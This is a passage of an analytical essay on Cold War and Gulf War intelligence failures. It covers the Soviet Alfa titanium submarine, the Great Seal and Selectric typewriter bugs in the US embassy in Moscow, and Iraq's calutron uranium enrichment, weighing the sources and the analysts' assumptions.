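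One expert brought several dozen formulae from published work, which he believed proved that titanium alloys dissolve in sea water. The Alfas later operated in sea water for years. A few others suggested that the display was Soviet disinformation and that the parts were only coated with aluminium paint. According to Thamm, the metallurgists' doubts pleased "the Rickover people", the American submarine community around Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. By then the first Alfa to enter regular service had probably joined the Soviet fleet, an event Weapons and Warfare dates to 26 December 1977.

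Human sources had also described a new submarine with a very small crew, 15 men in some reports and between 18 and 45 in others. An American nuclear submarine needed many more. Rickover's team answered that nobody could operate a nuclear submarine with so few people, and that automating so many vital controls would be irresponsible. Analysts put the reports aside for a time.

Calling such a boat "irresponsible" gave the US Navy a reason not to build one, but it was poor evidence about what the Soviet Navy would do. The claim that it was impossible was also doubtful, because some Western navies had already automated their own submarines with considerable success. The low figure had a basis in the first design, which Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues write called for a crew of 15 to 17, all of them officers, and an engine plant that ran unattended. The finished boats carried more men, about three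 dozen according to *Soviet Super Sub Was A Dead Fish In Combat* (Axe, 2026).

The same thing happened with the reactor. Analysts suspected that the Alfa cooled its reactor with liquid metal, which allows a smaller and lighter power plant than water does. The US Navy considered liquid metal less safe, and its excellent safety record with water supported that preference. Soviet planners weighed the danger differently and went ahead with the Alfa even after a 1968 accident killed nine of the crew of K-27, the submarine they had built to try out liquid-metal reactors. Outside analysts made a related error about Iraq before 1991, when they dismissed a method of enriching uranium as too inefficient for anyone to choose.

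These features look strange individually but make sense together, as Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues show by tracing the design back to its purpose. The Soviet Navy wanted an "interceptor" that could reach an enemy ship before the report of its position went out of date, which required a speed of about 40 knots. A submarine's speed depends largely on its engine power and the area of hull in contact with the water, so the designers needed a powerful engine and a small hull. A liquid-metal reactor provided the power in a small space, and automation reduced the space needed for the crew. The boat would still have been too heavy to meet the requirement with a steel hull, so the designers used titanium, which allowed thinner, lighter walls.

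Specialists who judged one feature at a time could easily miss this. A metallurgist could say how hard the welding would be but had no reason to know why a navy would put up with it. Rickover's engineers knew reactors and crews, but their own submarines had never had to meet this requirement.

### What persuaded the Navy

Thamm agreed with Lord's conclusion but thought that his approach, which relied heavily on photographs, had failed. He turned to human sources with help from the CIA. Analysts screened several thousand reports for mentions of titanium, and photo interpreters taught people in the field how to take more precise pictures. Meanwhile, production had visibly resumed. Sudomekh had launched another Alfa in mid-1974, and Severodvinsk had launched one in early 1976. The boats took far longer to build and fit out than other nuclear attack submarines, which was consistent with the reports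 of trouble with welding.

The CIA showed the old and new evidence to another panel of outside experts. Most of them again said that the Soviet Union probably could not build titanium pressure hulls in series. This time Naval Intelligence disagreed, with support from CIA analysts. The technical director of its support centre had decided that so many kinds of mutually supporting evidence outweighed the experts' opinion. The Director of Naval Intelligence sent Thamm to brief the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's second most senior officer, who found the case convincing and wanted it shared quickly with the whole Navy.

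A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the variety of evidence mattered. Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% chance that the hull is titanium, or odds of 1 to 99, and then receives five clues, each three times as likely to appear if the hull is titanium as if it isn't. If the clues are independent, each one triples the odds, and all five raise them to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. But five photographs of shiny metal are not independent, because a coat of aluminium paint would explain all of them. Together they count for little more than one clue, which would raise the probability only to about 3%.

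Paint would not explain the growth in titanium production, the altered halls, the welding trouble or the years of delay. Disinformation might, but it would have had to continue for a decade across two shipyards and a metals industry. An assessor who starts by calling the hull impossible has also set its probability at zero, and no evidence can then raise it.

Analysts should still listen to specialists, even after collecting a lot of evidence. The metallurgists knew more about titanium than Lord did, and their doubts were a good reason to start with low odds. Their knowledge was less useful for identifying the objects in the photographs. At the 1978 meeting most of them had ruled out ordinary steel, so anyone who rejected titanium needed another explanation for the parts, and the best one available was paint.

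In March 1979 American sensors detected the second Alfa on trials in the Barents Sea, travelling faster than 40 knots in moderately deep water. This was the most direct evidence anyone had obtained of what the boat could do, and it matched the assessment, which had described a hull shaped for such speeds. But it probably came too late to decide the argument. On 19 January the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command had already written to Naval Intelligence that the work on the Alfa had saved $325 million in new torpedo designs. Thamm says that nobody had officially credited this type of intelligence with so large a saving before.

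He doesn't explain how the command arrived at the figure. Presumably the Navy would otherwise have paid for torpedoes that could not catch the new submarines. The problem was real. In 1981 GAO's *The Navy's Advanced Lightweight Torpedo*, a review by Congress's auditors, warned that Soviet submarines had become significantly faster and could dive deeper since the Navy set its requirements for a new torpedo, and that the design might need improving. The review did not name the Alfa, but the Naval Undersea Museum says the Navy later upgraded its heavy torpedo, the Mk 48, to counter that submarine. A faster version went into production in 1980.

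The size of the crew took a little longer to settle. In 1981 someone walking by the Neva saw workers lower a large sphere into an Alfa. Thamm, who knew West German submarines well, recognised it as a type of rescue capsule that a German designer had developed. An engineer calculated that 37 to 39 large men would just fit inside. The capsule was also evidence against the analysts' assumption that the Soviet Navy cared little for its sailors' lives.

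### How much the boats were worth

The Soviet Union built only seven Alfas. They were noisy and lightly armed, and their unusual equipment was hard to maintain. The reactor coolant, a mixture of lead and bismuth, solidified below about 123 degrees Celsius, which could ruin the reactor. The base had to pipe in steam to keep it liquid whenever a boat shut its reactor down. After the heating system broke down in the 1980s, crews kept the reactors running even in port. On one boat, almost two tons of coolant leaked into the reactor compartment, and replacing the reactor took nearly nine years.

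Doug Littlejohns, a retired British submarine commander whom Axe quotes, called the Alfa a huge step forward in design and then asked, "what is the point?" Axe argues that the boats were too loud to survive a war. Their designers had accepted the noise because they expected an Alfa to outrun any torpedo. Their speed was an advantage only as long as the other side's torpedoes stayed slow, which fits Marshall's point that military power depends on the opponent. Still, a handful of troublesome submarines pushed the US Navy to upgrade a major weapon.

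American analysts who took the Alfa seriously also made mistakes, because they overestimated it. In 1971 the CIA thought nine might be operational by the middle of 1975. By then the first had left service and no other had entered it. Lord expected the boats to dive deeper than any American submarine, and the later assessment put them beyond the effective reach of American anti-submarine weapons. Sources still disagree about how deep they could dive. Axe gives a depth of 2,400 feet (about 730 metres), while Weapons and Warfare gives a test depth of 400 metres, comparable to American submarines of the time, and says Western intelligence had believed the class could go deeper. The lower figure fits better with the reason for using titanium. A stronger metal can allow either a deeper dive or a thinner hull, and the Soviet designers wanted a thin, light hull for speed. Analysts who had correctly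 identified the metal seem to have assumed it was chosen for depth.

They may also have misread the boat's mission. Ward (2024), in *Out of the Blue*, argues that Western navies inferred aggressive Soviet aims from new Soviet ships, and that this helped to justify the American naval build-up of the 1980s. He does not base the argument on the Alfa, but it applies to the class. Thamm's colleagues presented the Alfa as a serious threat to American and allied forces, while the U.S. Naval Institute describes a reported role of attacking missile submarines that came near the Soviet coast. The Alfa could threaten American missile submarines in either role, but a short-range interceptor is weak evidence of a plan to fight across the oceans.

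Thamm was on the winning side of the dispute. He gives the sceptics' reasoning fairly but doesn't name the experts on either panel or let them answer. Some of his details are also doubtful. He writes that the first Alfa spent seven or eight years on the building ways, but Rawool-Sullivan and colleagues date the revised design to 1965 and the boat was in the water by April 1969, which leaves about four years. He also repeats a press report that its reactor melted down in 1970, but in September 1971 the CIA still expected the boat to become operational, and Weapons and Warfare puts the failure in 1972. The 1971 memorandum confirms, independently of Thamm, that American analysts had identified a nuclear submarine with unusual features within two and a half years of the launch.

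Selection bias also makes it difficult to draw advice from the story. Lord held to an unpopular theory for eight years while qualified people told him it was impossible, and he was right. Other analysts have presumably done the same and been wrong, but an intelligence journal is much less likely to publish an article about them.

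## Soviet listening devices in the US embassy in Moscow

American diplomats in Moscow were sure that the Soviet Union was eavesdropping on them and assumed that most walls hid a microphone. Security teams repeatedly searched the embassy and the ambassador's house, but they were wrong about how the Soviet Union was listening. A microphone in a wooden carving went unnoticed for years after the Second World War, and sensors inside electric typewriters went unnoticed from about 1976 to 1984.

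### A microphone without a battery

In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren presented a carved Great Seal of the United States to Averell Harriman, the American ambassador. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), a technical history of the first device, dates the gift to 4 August, though other accounts put it earlier that year. The carving hung in the study at Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, until Harriman's third successor, George Kennan, arrived in 1952.

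In 1950 two senators who had studied embassy security, Theodore Green and Henry Cabot Lodge, said they were confident that nobody had overtaken the United States in listening devices. Kennan was less sure. Soviet workers had just redecorated Spaso House for him, which gave them an excellent chance to plant something. In his memoirs, excerpted in *The Great Seal Bug Part 3*, he recalls that the standard detectors "revealed nothing at all". He thought that either the Soviets had given up bugging, though he saw no other sign that they had, or the detectors were out of date.

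The FBI (1952) later took the device apart. Its main part was a hollow copper cylinder about an inch across, with a nine-inch antenna and very thin metal foil stretched over one end. The cylinder resonated at a particular radio frequency, much as an empty bottle gives a particular note when someone blows across it. To listen, Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at the carving from outside the house, and the antenna picked up some of the beam's energy and sent it out again. When people spoke in the study, the sound passed through pinholes in the wood and shook the foil. This slightly changed the cylinder's resonance, which changed the strength of the returning signal. A receiver outside could turn those changes back into speech.

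The device had no battery, wires or transmitter of its own. A search team with a radio receiver could detect it only while the beam was on, and the operators could switch the beam off when a team arrived. Engineers also checked the carving with a metal detector twice in 1951 but missed the device. According to ASIS's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), an article by the former State Department security technologist Ken Stanley, the detector registered the screws and studs on the back but nothing in the middle, because the cylinder contained no iron or steel.

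### How the Americans found it

The first clue came by accident in 1951, when someone at the British embassy who was monitoring Soviet military aircraft by radio heard a colleague's voice. A British team stripped an office down to its frame and found nothing, although one of its engineers reported strong radio signals while the device was in use. An American officer then overheard a colleague in the same way. According to the FBI, this happened to embassy staff several times over more than a year. John Ford and Joseph Bezjian searched on behalf of the State Department, also found nothing, and concluded that the Soviets had removed the device.

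According to Ford's memoir, quoted in *The Great Seal Bug Part 2*, he and his colleagues went to Moscow in March 1951 to look for a tiny microphone that someone could activate by radio from a distance. He wrote this after the device was found, so hindsight may have made their idea seem clearer than it was. If he remembered correctly, they had thought of the right channel at least a year before they found the device, but their search could not detect it while the radio beam that activated it was off.

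In September 1952 Bezjian changed the method. He stayed at Spaso House as a guest for several days and had his equipment brought in separately, so that the household staff would not notice a search. To give the eavesdroppers a reason to switch on, Kennan pretended to dictate a secret despatch to his secretary, reading from an old one that the State Department had already published. Bezjian listened with a receiver that responded to strong signals over a wide band, so he did not have to guess the frequency. He soon heard Kennan's voice and followed the signal to a corner of the study. There he took the carving off the wall and, as Kennan watched, used a mason's hammer on the wall and then on the carving.

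Radar engineers already used such cavities, and an engineer at the American company RCA had patented a microphone of this type in 1941. The U.S. Department of State's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011) defends the two senators on the grounds that nobody had surpassed American technology. But Western security officers had never seen anyone use a cavity for spying, so they didn't look for one in an ambassador's study even though they knew the physics.

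The Naval Research Laboratory quickly built equipment to find more devices of the same type. The equipment sent out radio waves over a wide range of frequencies, played a tone and listened for the tone in the signals that came back. The FBI warned that even successful use of this equipment would not assure security, because it could find only one type of device. The FBI's report suggested measures that would work against many types, such as holding conversations inside a tent of heavy cloth or through headsets. These measures would be inconvenient, but people could use them without knowing what kind of microphone they were defending against.

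Later searches in Moscow found no more of these devices. Stanley thinks the Soviets had removed any others, and a number 11 scratched on the cylinder suggests there were some. The FBI found a larger hollow in the carving, which had probably held an earlier device, perhaps an ordinary battery-powered transmitter. Nobody knows when the Soviets replaced it. Harriman's successor remembered that a Russian handyman once took the carving away for about a week to repair a crack.

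### Reading the keys of a typewriter

The typewriter bugs did not record speech. Maneki (2012) wrote a history of them, *Learning from the Enemy*, for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Maneki, a historian at the agency, drew on its files and on interviews with the people who found the bugs.

An IBM Selectric typewriter prints with a ball that has all its characters on the surface. When a typist presses a key, small metal parts tilt and turn the ball until the right character faces the paper. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* explains that six of these parts control the ball. Each either moves or stays still, and each character key produces its own combination, so anyone who can read the six positions knows which key the typist pressed. Six parts allow 64 combinations, and the machine needs only 44 because capitals use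 the same combinations as small letters.

Soviet technicians replaced the six parts with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced an aluminium bar under the keyboard with a hollow one that held six magnetic sensors and the electronics. Each keystroke moved some of the magnets, and the sensors detected the movement through the metal of the bar.

The device converted each keystroke into a four-digit binary code, stored up to eight codes, and sent them in one short radio burst to a nearby listening post. Four binary digits allow only 16 codes, so some characters must have shared one. Crypto Museum guesses that the rarer letters did, and that Soviet analysts worked out the right letter from its neighbours. Maneki confirms that the text was ambiguous and that NSA used probability to work out how the Soviets likely recovered it. The sensors also missed the space bar, the shift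 key and the hyphen. Even if no characters had shared a code, "Meet Ivan at noon" would have arrived as "meetivanatnoon", which is still readable.

When the story reached the press in 1985, a bugging expert told *Discover* magazine that the Soviets must have recorded the sound of the typing and measured the time between each keystroke and the ball's impact. An NSA engineer told Maneki that this was a good idea but wrong. In 2011, the State Department's history still described recorded "keystroke sounds". People who knew the typewriter was bugged kept assuming that the bug worked by listening.

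NSA and other agencies eventually found 16 bugged machines, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. Maneki gives these shipping dates and power sources:

| Shipped | Destination | Machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
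| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |
| April 1977 and March 1982 | Leningrad | 3 | Battery |

The operation as a whole went undetected for about eight years, as usually reported, but most of the machines in Moscow had been there for less than three.

### Why the sweeps missed the typewriters

Security teams constantly swept the embassy's most secure floors, according to *Our Spies Are Dying*, a chapter from Eric Haseltine's *The Spy in Moscow Station*, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The device sent bursts too short for the older instruments to register, at irregular intervals that depended on the typist's speed. The Soviets also put the bursts in the same frequency band as their television stations so that a searcher would mistake them for part of a broadcast. As with the carving, an operator outside could turn the device off during a search.

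Newer instruments that could add up faint signals over time might have detected a bugged typewriter, but only with luck. Someone would have had to be typing on it, with the bug switched on, while the searcher was tuned to the right band. Because a sweep was so unlikely to detect a bug, finding nothing should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether the typewriters were bugged.

Another standard instrument, the nonlinear detector, could find electronics even when they were switched off. It beams radio waves at an object and picks up the multiples of the original frequency that electronic components tend to send back. The typewriter bug contained a filter that suppressed them. Maneki infers that its designers knew how American teams searched. If so, the detector's success with earlier bugs was a poor guide to whether it would find this one, because the Soviets had designed the bug to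 evade it.

Looking inside the machine did not help much either, because the hollow bar looked like a single piece of metal. According to Crypto Museum, even a trained IBM engineer could not have told it from the original.

### What the searchers took for granted

In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in a chimney at the embassy, and the intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for. According to the State Department's history, it may have collected signals from the typewriters. A technician who examined typewriters that year assumed that any bug would draw on the machine's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that started it. Maneki explains that he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time. But her shipping dates include a typewriter with a mains-powered bug, sent to Moscow in November 1977, so he may have overlooked that one or never examined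 it.

Some people did press for a wider search. New York Journal of Books' *The Spy in Moscow Station*, a review of Haseltine's book, describes how the NSA engineer Charles Gandy kept warning about the Moscow embassy through 1978 and 1979, although crises elsewhere took up most of his time. The Cipher Brief's *Book Review*, which is critical of the book, accepts that Gandy met resistance from other agencies. But The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019) points out that Haseltine relied heavily on interviews with Gandy. This account, like Thamm's of the submarine, therefore comes largely from the side that proved to be right.

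The Americans had also misjudged what was worth bugging. Before 1984 they believed that the Soviets used only microphones against the embassy. When the NSA began to search, many of its specialists expected to find a bug in the cipher machines, which scramble messages before transmission. But staff prepared nearly every telegram on an IBM typewriter before taking it to be enciphered, so by bugging the typewriters the Soviets could get the message without breaking the cipher. Marines guarded the cipher machines, while the typewriters had travelled to Moscow as ordinary unescorted freight, against the State Department's own rules, and one had spent a night in Soviet customs.

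The Americans might have inferred from the Soviet Union's own precautions that electric typewriters were vulnerable. The Soviet Union forbade its embassy staff to use them for secret documents, shipped manual typewriters in diplomatic bags and stored them in sealed containers. Maneki doesn't say when the Americans learned of these rules, so they may not have known in time.

Some of the errors came from a low opinion of Soviet engineering. Lincoln Faurer, who ran NSA during the search, said in 1986 that people had tended to think the United States was ahead in technical matters and had since met "surprise after surprise". The bugs contained a type of computer memory that NSA's engineers had never seen.

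### The warning and the search

In 1983 the French told the Americans that they had found a Soviet bug in communications equipment at the French embassy in Moscow. NSA analysts examined the bug and saw that making its components required a large, modern industry. They reasoned that nobody would build such an industry for a single device, and that if the Soviets went to this much trouble to spy on France, they would surely do the same to the United States.

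NSA decided to remove the embassy's communications and office equipment, replace it, and examine the old machines at home, rather than search only for copies of the French bug. This helped, because the bugs in the American typewriters turned out to be very different from the French one. President Reagan approved the plan, called GUNMAN, in February 1984. The ambassador told his staff that they were getting an upgrade. About ten tons of new equipment went to Moscow that spring, and about 11 tons came back. Most of it had to be carried up and down the stairs because the Soviets had shut off the lift for "preventive maintenance".

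About 25 people inspected the old equipment, mostly in trailers at NSA's headquarters. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the film with known standards for that model. They began with the cipher machines and found nothing in them. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw rows of circuits inside the metal bar.

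The coil was in one of the places where the technician had looked in 1978. By 1984, ten of the 13 bugged machines in Moscow had bugs that ran on mains power, so repeating his limited inspection might well have found some of them. The man who discovered the coil credited luck and said he could easily have missed it after so many X-rays.

His colleagues spent the next morning arguing about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could account for extra circuits. They decided it was one because there was no innocent reason to put so many circuits inside a structural bar.

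NSA had been able to buy only 50 of the 250 replacement typewriters it needed, so it took machines from the most sensitive offices and left the rest. Six of the 44 that came back had bugs. NSA then taught inspectors from other agencies what to look for, and they found the other ten in Moscow and Leningrad. Searching for that particular device worked well once inspectors knew its design.

### Comparing a machine with a clean one

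A team that compares a machine with an untouched example can look for any difference without knowing its purpose in advance, while a radio sweep looks for behavior already seen in earlier bugs. X-rays could reveal a magnet, a battery or an extra circuit even if the device was switched off or hid its transmissions in a television band. Nuclear inspectors use a similar principle when they test dust for uranium whose composition differs from that of natural uranium.

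This greatly widens coverage but can't make it complete. The comparison reveals only changes that X-rays can show, in objects that someone has thought to examine. The X-rays in NSA's trailers would have missed a microphone in the embassy wall. If the Soviets had tampered with the reference machine too, the two would have matched. Sometimes there is no reference, as with the carved seal, although an X-ray would probably have shown a metal cylinder where there should have been only wood.

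Comparison also produces false alarms, since ordinary machines differ from one another. NSA often found that the embassy's equipment did not match its original diagrams. Before shipping each replacement, NSA staff took it apart, X-rayed it and recorded any oddities, so that inspectors could later compare the machine with its own earlier state.

The method was also slow and expensive. The team used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid X-ray film, although Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year, and one analyst had been discouraging colleagues from X-raying so much. That effort would be hard to justify for every office in every embassy without a specific warning. Such a search could have found the bugs in 1978, but nobody then had evidence as strong as the French device.

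### How much the Soviets learned

Nobody has established how much damage either device did. CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* says it is difficult to determine what the Soviets learned through the carving. Secretary of State George Marshall used the study as an office during negotiations in Moscow in 1947, so the Soviets may have heard valuable conversations, but it isn't certain that the device was working then.

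The FBI tried to find out where each bugged typewriter had stood and who had used it. It couldn't, because the State Department destroyed such records every two years and rotated its staff about as often. Investigators found no sign that any American had helped the Soviets. They thought Soviet intelligence had probably installed the bugs while the machines were in customs, a job that NSA engineers estimated would take a skilled technician half an hour.

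Maneki calls the typewriters a "lucrative source of information". According to the State Department's history, the damage may have been minor, and the batteries in a couple of the bugs were dead. The department said publicly that there was no evidence the Soviets had ever acted on what they read. That is weak reassurance, since a government protecting a good source will try to hide any sign of using it. The State Department and NSA also both had an interest in how serious the damage was judged to be. The State Department had failed to protect the machines, while NSA's standing in embassy security rose sharply after it found the bugs.

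Haseltine's book began with the question of how the Soviets were catching American spies in Moscow, and it concludes that the typewriters were "somewhat helpful—although far from necessary" for identifying CIA officers. The Cipher Brief adds that two well-known arrests of CIA officers resulted from separate, well-documented betrayals, and that human informers usually do more harm than bugs. Neither point covers what the Soviets learned from the typewriters about diplomacy, the subject of most of what the embassy typed.

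## Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991

Iraq's secret nuclear programme of the 1980s enriched uranium by a method that Western experts knew well, whereas the Soviet typewriter bugs contained parts that American engineers had never seen. Americans had invented the method, used it to make the Hiroshima bomb and then described it in print, but Western experts had decided that nobody would use it again.

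### What the experts were watching for

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5% for most power reactors and much higher for a weapon. It is difficult because the two forms are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, calls obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon. By the 1980s the efficient way to enrich uranium was to spin uranium gas at very high speed in centrifuges. Governments restricted exports of the special steels and machine tools needed to build them. These controls slowed countries down, and attempts to get around them gave assessors something to look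 for.

Electromagnetic separation enriches uranium using large magnets. The Americans called their machines calutrons, after the University of California, and ran them in 1944 and 1945 before switching to a cheaper process. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Analysts remembered calutrons as slow and inefficient, so they discounted the possibility that Iraq was using them, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

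Jay Davis, an American accelerator physicist, and David Kay, an official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), they call the failure to detect Iraq's uranium enrichment a major intelligence error. They blame the intelligence services, independent experts and the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

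### Inefficient for whom?

A method is inefficient if another would do the same job with fewer resources. By the end of 1945, the United States had a more efficient alternative to electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, and it switched. Iraq had different options, according to *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) by David Albright, an American specialist on nuclear proliferation, and Khidhir Hamza, a former senior scientist in the Iraqi programme. An Iraqi study finished in 1981 ranked electromagnetic separation first and gaseous diffusion second, and judged centrifuges too difficult. Iraq later gave up on gaseous diffusion as well, partly, its officials told inspectors, because they didn't think they could buy the supplies without attracting attention.

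Calutrons presented fewer such problems. The American government had published the details between 1946 and 1956. *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, a July 1991 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, mentions a 1958 book that explained the wartime scientists' main difficulties and how to overcome them. The materials and components were ordinary industrial goods that no government controlled. The machines used a lot of electricity, but Iraq had large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time.

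Money mattered less to Iraq than analysts assumed. The government spent billions of dollars on the programme during a war with Iran that threatened its survival. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who appears to have led the work, saw part of the spending that looked wasteful to outsiders as an investment. He told inspectors that enrichment would also leave the country with factories and trained people it could use for other things.

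The analysts also based their assessment on an old version of the machine. Iraqi engineers added modern electronics and computer controls, which made it more reliable and let it run more of the time. Davis and Kay think the failure to allow for such improvements contributed a good deal to the misjudgement.

The American experience with calutrons should have made the experts more careful. The United States paid for them in 1944 because it was in a hurry and had no better process ready. Analysts concluded that the method was poor value, but overlooked that a government that badly wanted a bomb would use it anyway. Admiral Rickover's engineers had made the same mistake about the Soviet titanium submarine.

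The experts were largely right about the method. The Iraqi plant turned out to be enormous, expensive and late. Their mistake was to think that these drawbacks would stop Iraq from building it. Eleven years after the discovery, the CIA still called the process an "antiquated technique" in a short assessment, *Iraq* (2002), in the same sentence that named it as Iraq's most successful.

### What the inspectors found

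The ceasefire required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and let the United Nations inspect it. The first team arrived in May 1991. Iraq had already removed equipment, knocked down buildings and bulldozed rubble into others to confuse the inspectors. While the team was there, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic enrichment project.

In June observers noticed trucks moving large round objects that might be parts of magnets. Inspectors tried to see them at one military site. They waited three days for permission to enter and found it empty. On 28 June they arrived at another site, near Fallujah, without warning. The guards kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the compound and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired on the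 photographers and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment programme, but it still denied that it meant to build weapons until inspectors found bomb-design documents in Baghdad that September.

Davis and Kay valued the whole nuclear programme between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and estimated that it had 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. These figures are rough; experts told the New York Times in September 1991 that the programme involved 10,000 people or more. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, was to cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy further north at Ash Sharqat.

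Tarmiya had produced very little. Its main hall had room for 70 separators, but when the bombing began, eight were running and 17 more were being assembled. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, a level used in reactor fuel. It had made material above 10% only in amounts of less than a gram. The US government's Persian Gulf War Illness Task Force also knew of only about half a kilogram from the plant.

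### How close Iraq was

People who studied this evidence disagreed about how soon Iraq would have had a bomb, partly because they were estimating different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American analysts in 1990, reported by the New York Times | One crude device, in a crash programme | Less than a year |
| The same analysts | Regular production of weapons | 5 to 10 years |
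| Los Angeles Times, July 1991 | A full-scale nuclear test | Before the end of 1991 |
| Ahmed Hashim, a consultant quoted by the New York Times | A reasonably sophisticated weapon | 1993 or 1994 |
| Davis and Kay | Enough enriched uranium for a bomb | 18 to 30 months |
| Albright and Hamza | The plant's first target amount, about one bomb's worth | 1992 at the earliest, or 1993 or later |

The figure of 18 to 30 months comes from the summary printed above Davis and Kay's article. In the article itself, they say they do not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 separators up to design performance. They add that the equipment was excellent and that its designers had solved the relevant problems in the prototypes.

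A period of 18 to 30 months from January 1991 ends between mid-1992 and mid-1993, close to Albright and Hamza's estimate. Their earlier date assumes that the plant worked well and that Iraq started with a stock of partly enriched uranium. Iraq had looked for such a stock abroad and said it had not found one. Albright and Hamza say the plant was already at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

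The pace of installation suggests that even 1993 was optimistic. Workers began installing separators in January 1990 at about one a month, a rate that would not have filled the hall until late 1995. They might have sped up, and Iraq didn't need every machine to produce a bomb's worth of uranium, but meeting the 1993 date would still have required considerably faster progress.

Some of the Iraqis involved thought the effort hopeless. The Associated Press (2003) reported that Imad Khadduri, a scientist in the programme, accused its chief of "blatant exaggeration" in telling Saddam Hussein how much material it was producing. The dean of sciences at Baghdad University compared the work to building sand castles. These scientists were speaking a few months after the American invasion, when they had good reason to make the programme look harmless. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer,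 a Norwegian historian of the programme who drew on new Iraqi sources, finds "gross inefficiencies" but still puts Iraq on the threshold of a nuclear capability by 1991.

The American estimate of less than a year for a crude device seems fairly accurate, even though the analysts had missed the main programme. In August 1990 Iraq started a crash effort to take highly enriched uranium out of reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and build one weapon within six months. The effort was several months behind schedule when the bombing stopped it. Albright and Hamza judged that in January 1991 Iraq was between a few months and a year from building an explosive device by this route, though not one that would fit on a missile.

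### A warning from Geneva

The physicist André Gsponer says he worked out in 1979 what Iraq was doing. He was then at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, working on an experiment with an unusually large magnet. According to *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008), an Iraqi engineer sent by Jafar visited the laboratory and asked the physicist in charge of the magnet how it was built. That physicist thought little of the visit but mentioned it to Gsponer, who had been reading about military uses of accelerators. Gsponer concluded that the only plausible reason for such questions was an interest in calutrons.

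Gsponer left CERN in 1980 to direct a small peace research institute. That year, at a conference in Geneva to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he wrote a paper warning that electromagnetic separation could now spread nuclear weapons, and named Iraq. According to the journalist Suren Erkman, who made the story public in 1995, the disarmament community showed no interest. Experts also told Gsponer that talking about it could be dangerous for him and his former colleagues, and he stopped.

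CERN reacted angrily to Erkman's article. Its director-general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, wrote to the newspaper that the article had shown no direct link between the laboratory and an Iraqi bomb, and that the engineer had received only published information. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate who had worked at CERN for decades, wrote that the magnet's basic design was of "no conceivable interest for calutrons" and that Gsponer had invented the connection. Iraq did eventually choose a different magnet design.

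Steinberger's point about the magnet is a good one, but it doesn't settle what the visitor wanted, because someone learning to build large magnets might ask about one he would never copy. Hamza later gave independent support for the general story. In an interview quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, he said that Iraq had looked for magnet-design software for electromagnetic separation in the 1970s, that Jafar brought CERN's programs home in 1974, and that Iraq later sent others back for more. Hamza was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and he does not confirm the specific visit Gsponer describes.

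Gsponer also cites an article by Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist. In the early 1980s Jafar asked, through Wilson, to borrow separated isotopes from Oak Ridge, the American laboratory that still had working calutrons. Gsponer reads this as an attempt to make contact with calutron experts. This is weak support, because Wilson thought the isotopes were of no use for a bomb and wanted Oak Ridge to lend them.

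Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, published in The National Interest, summarises her account of the earlier work as "basically drifting". Hamza, however, dates the weapons programme to the early 1970s. Even if Braut-Hegghammer is right, scientists can study a method before their government decides to use it. The Iraqi study that ranked electromagnetic separation first was finished in 1981, so work on it had probably begun earlier. Gsponer seems to have been right about the method, but it is much less clear what he could have known in 1979 about a decision to build a bomb.

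He and his co-authors go further and argue that Western governments must have known about the programme and found it useful as a reason for war. They offer no direct evidence. One physicist's warning, based on an inference from a second-hand conversation, could easily have had no effect even if nobody suppressed it.

### How the programme stayed hidden

Three separate failures protected the Iraqi programme, and correcting any one of them would have left the other two in place.

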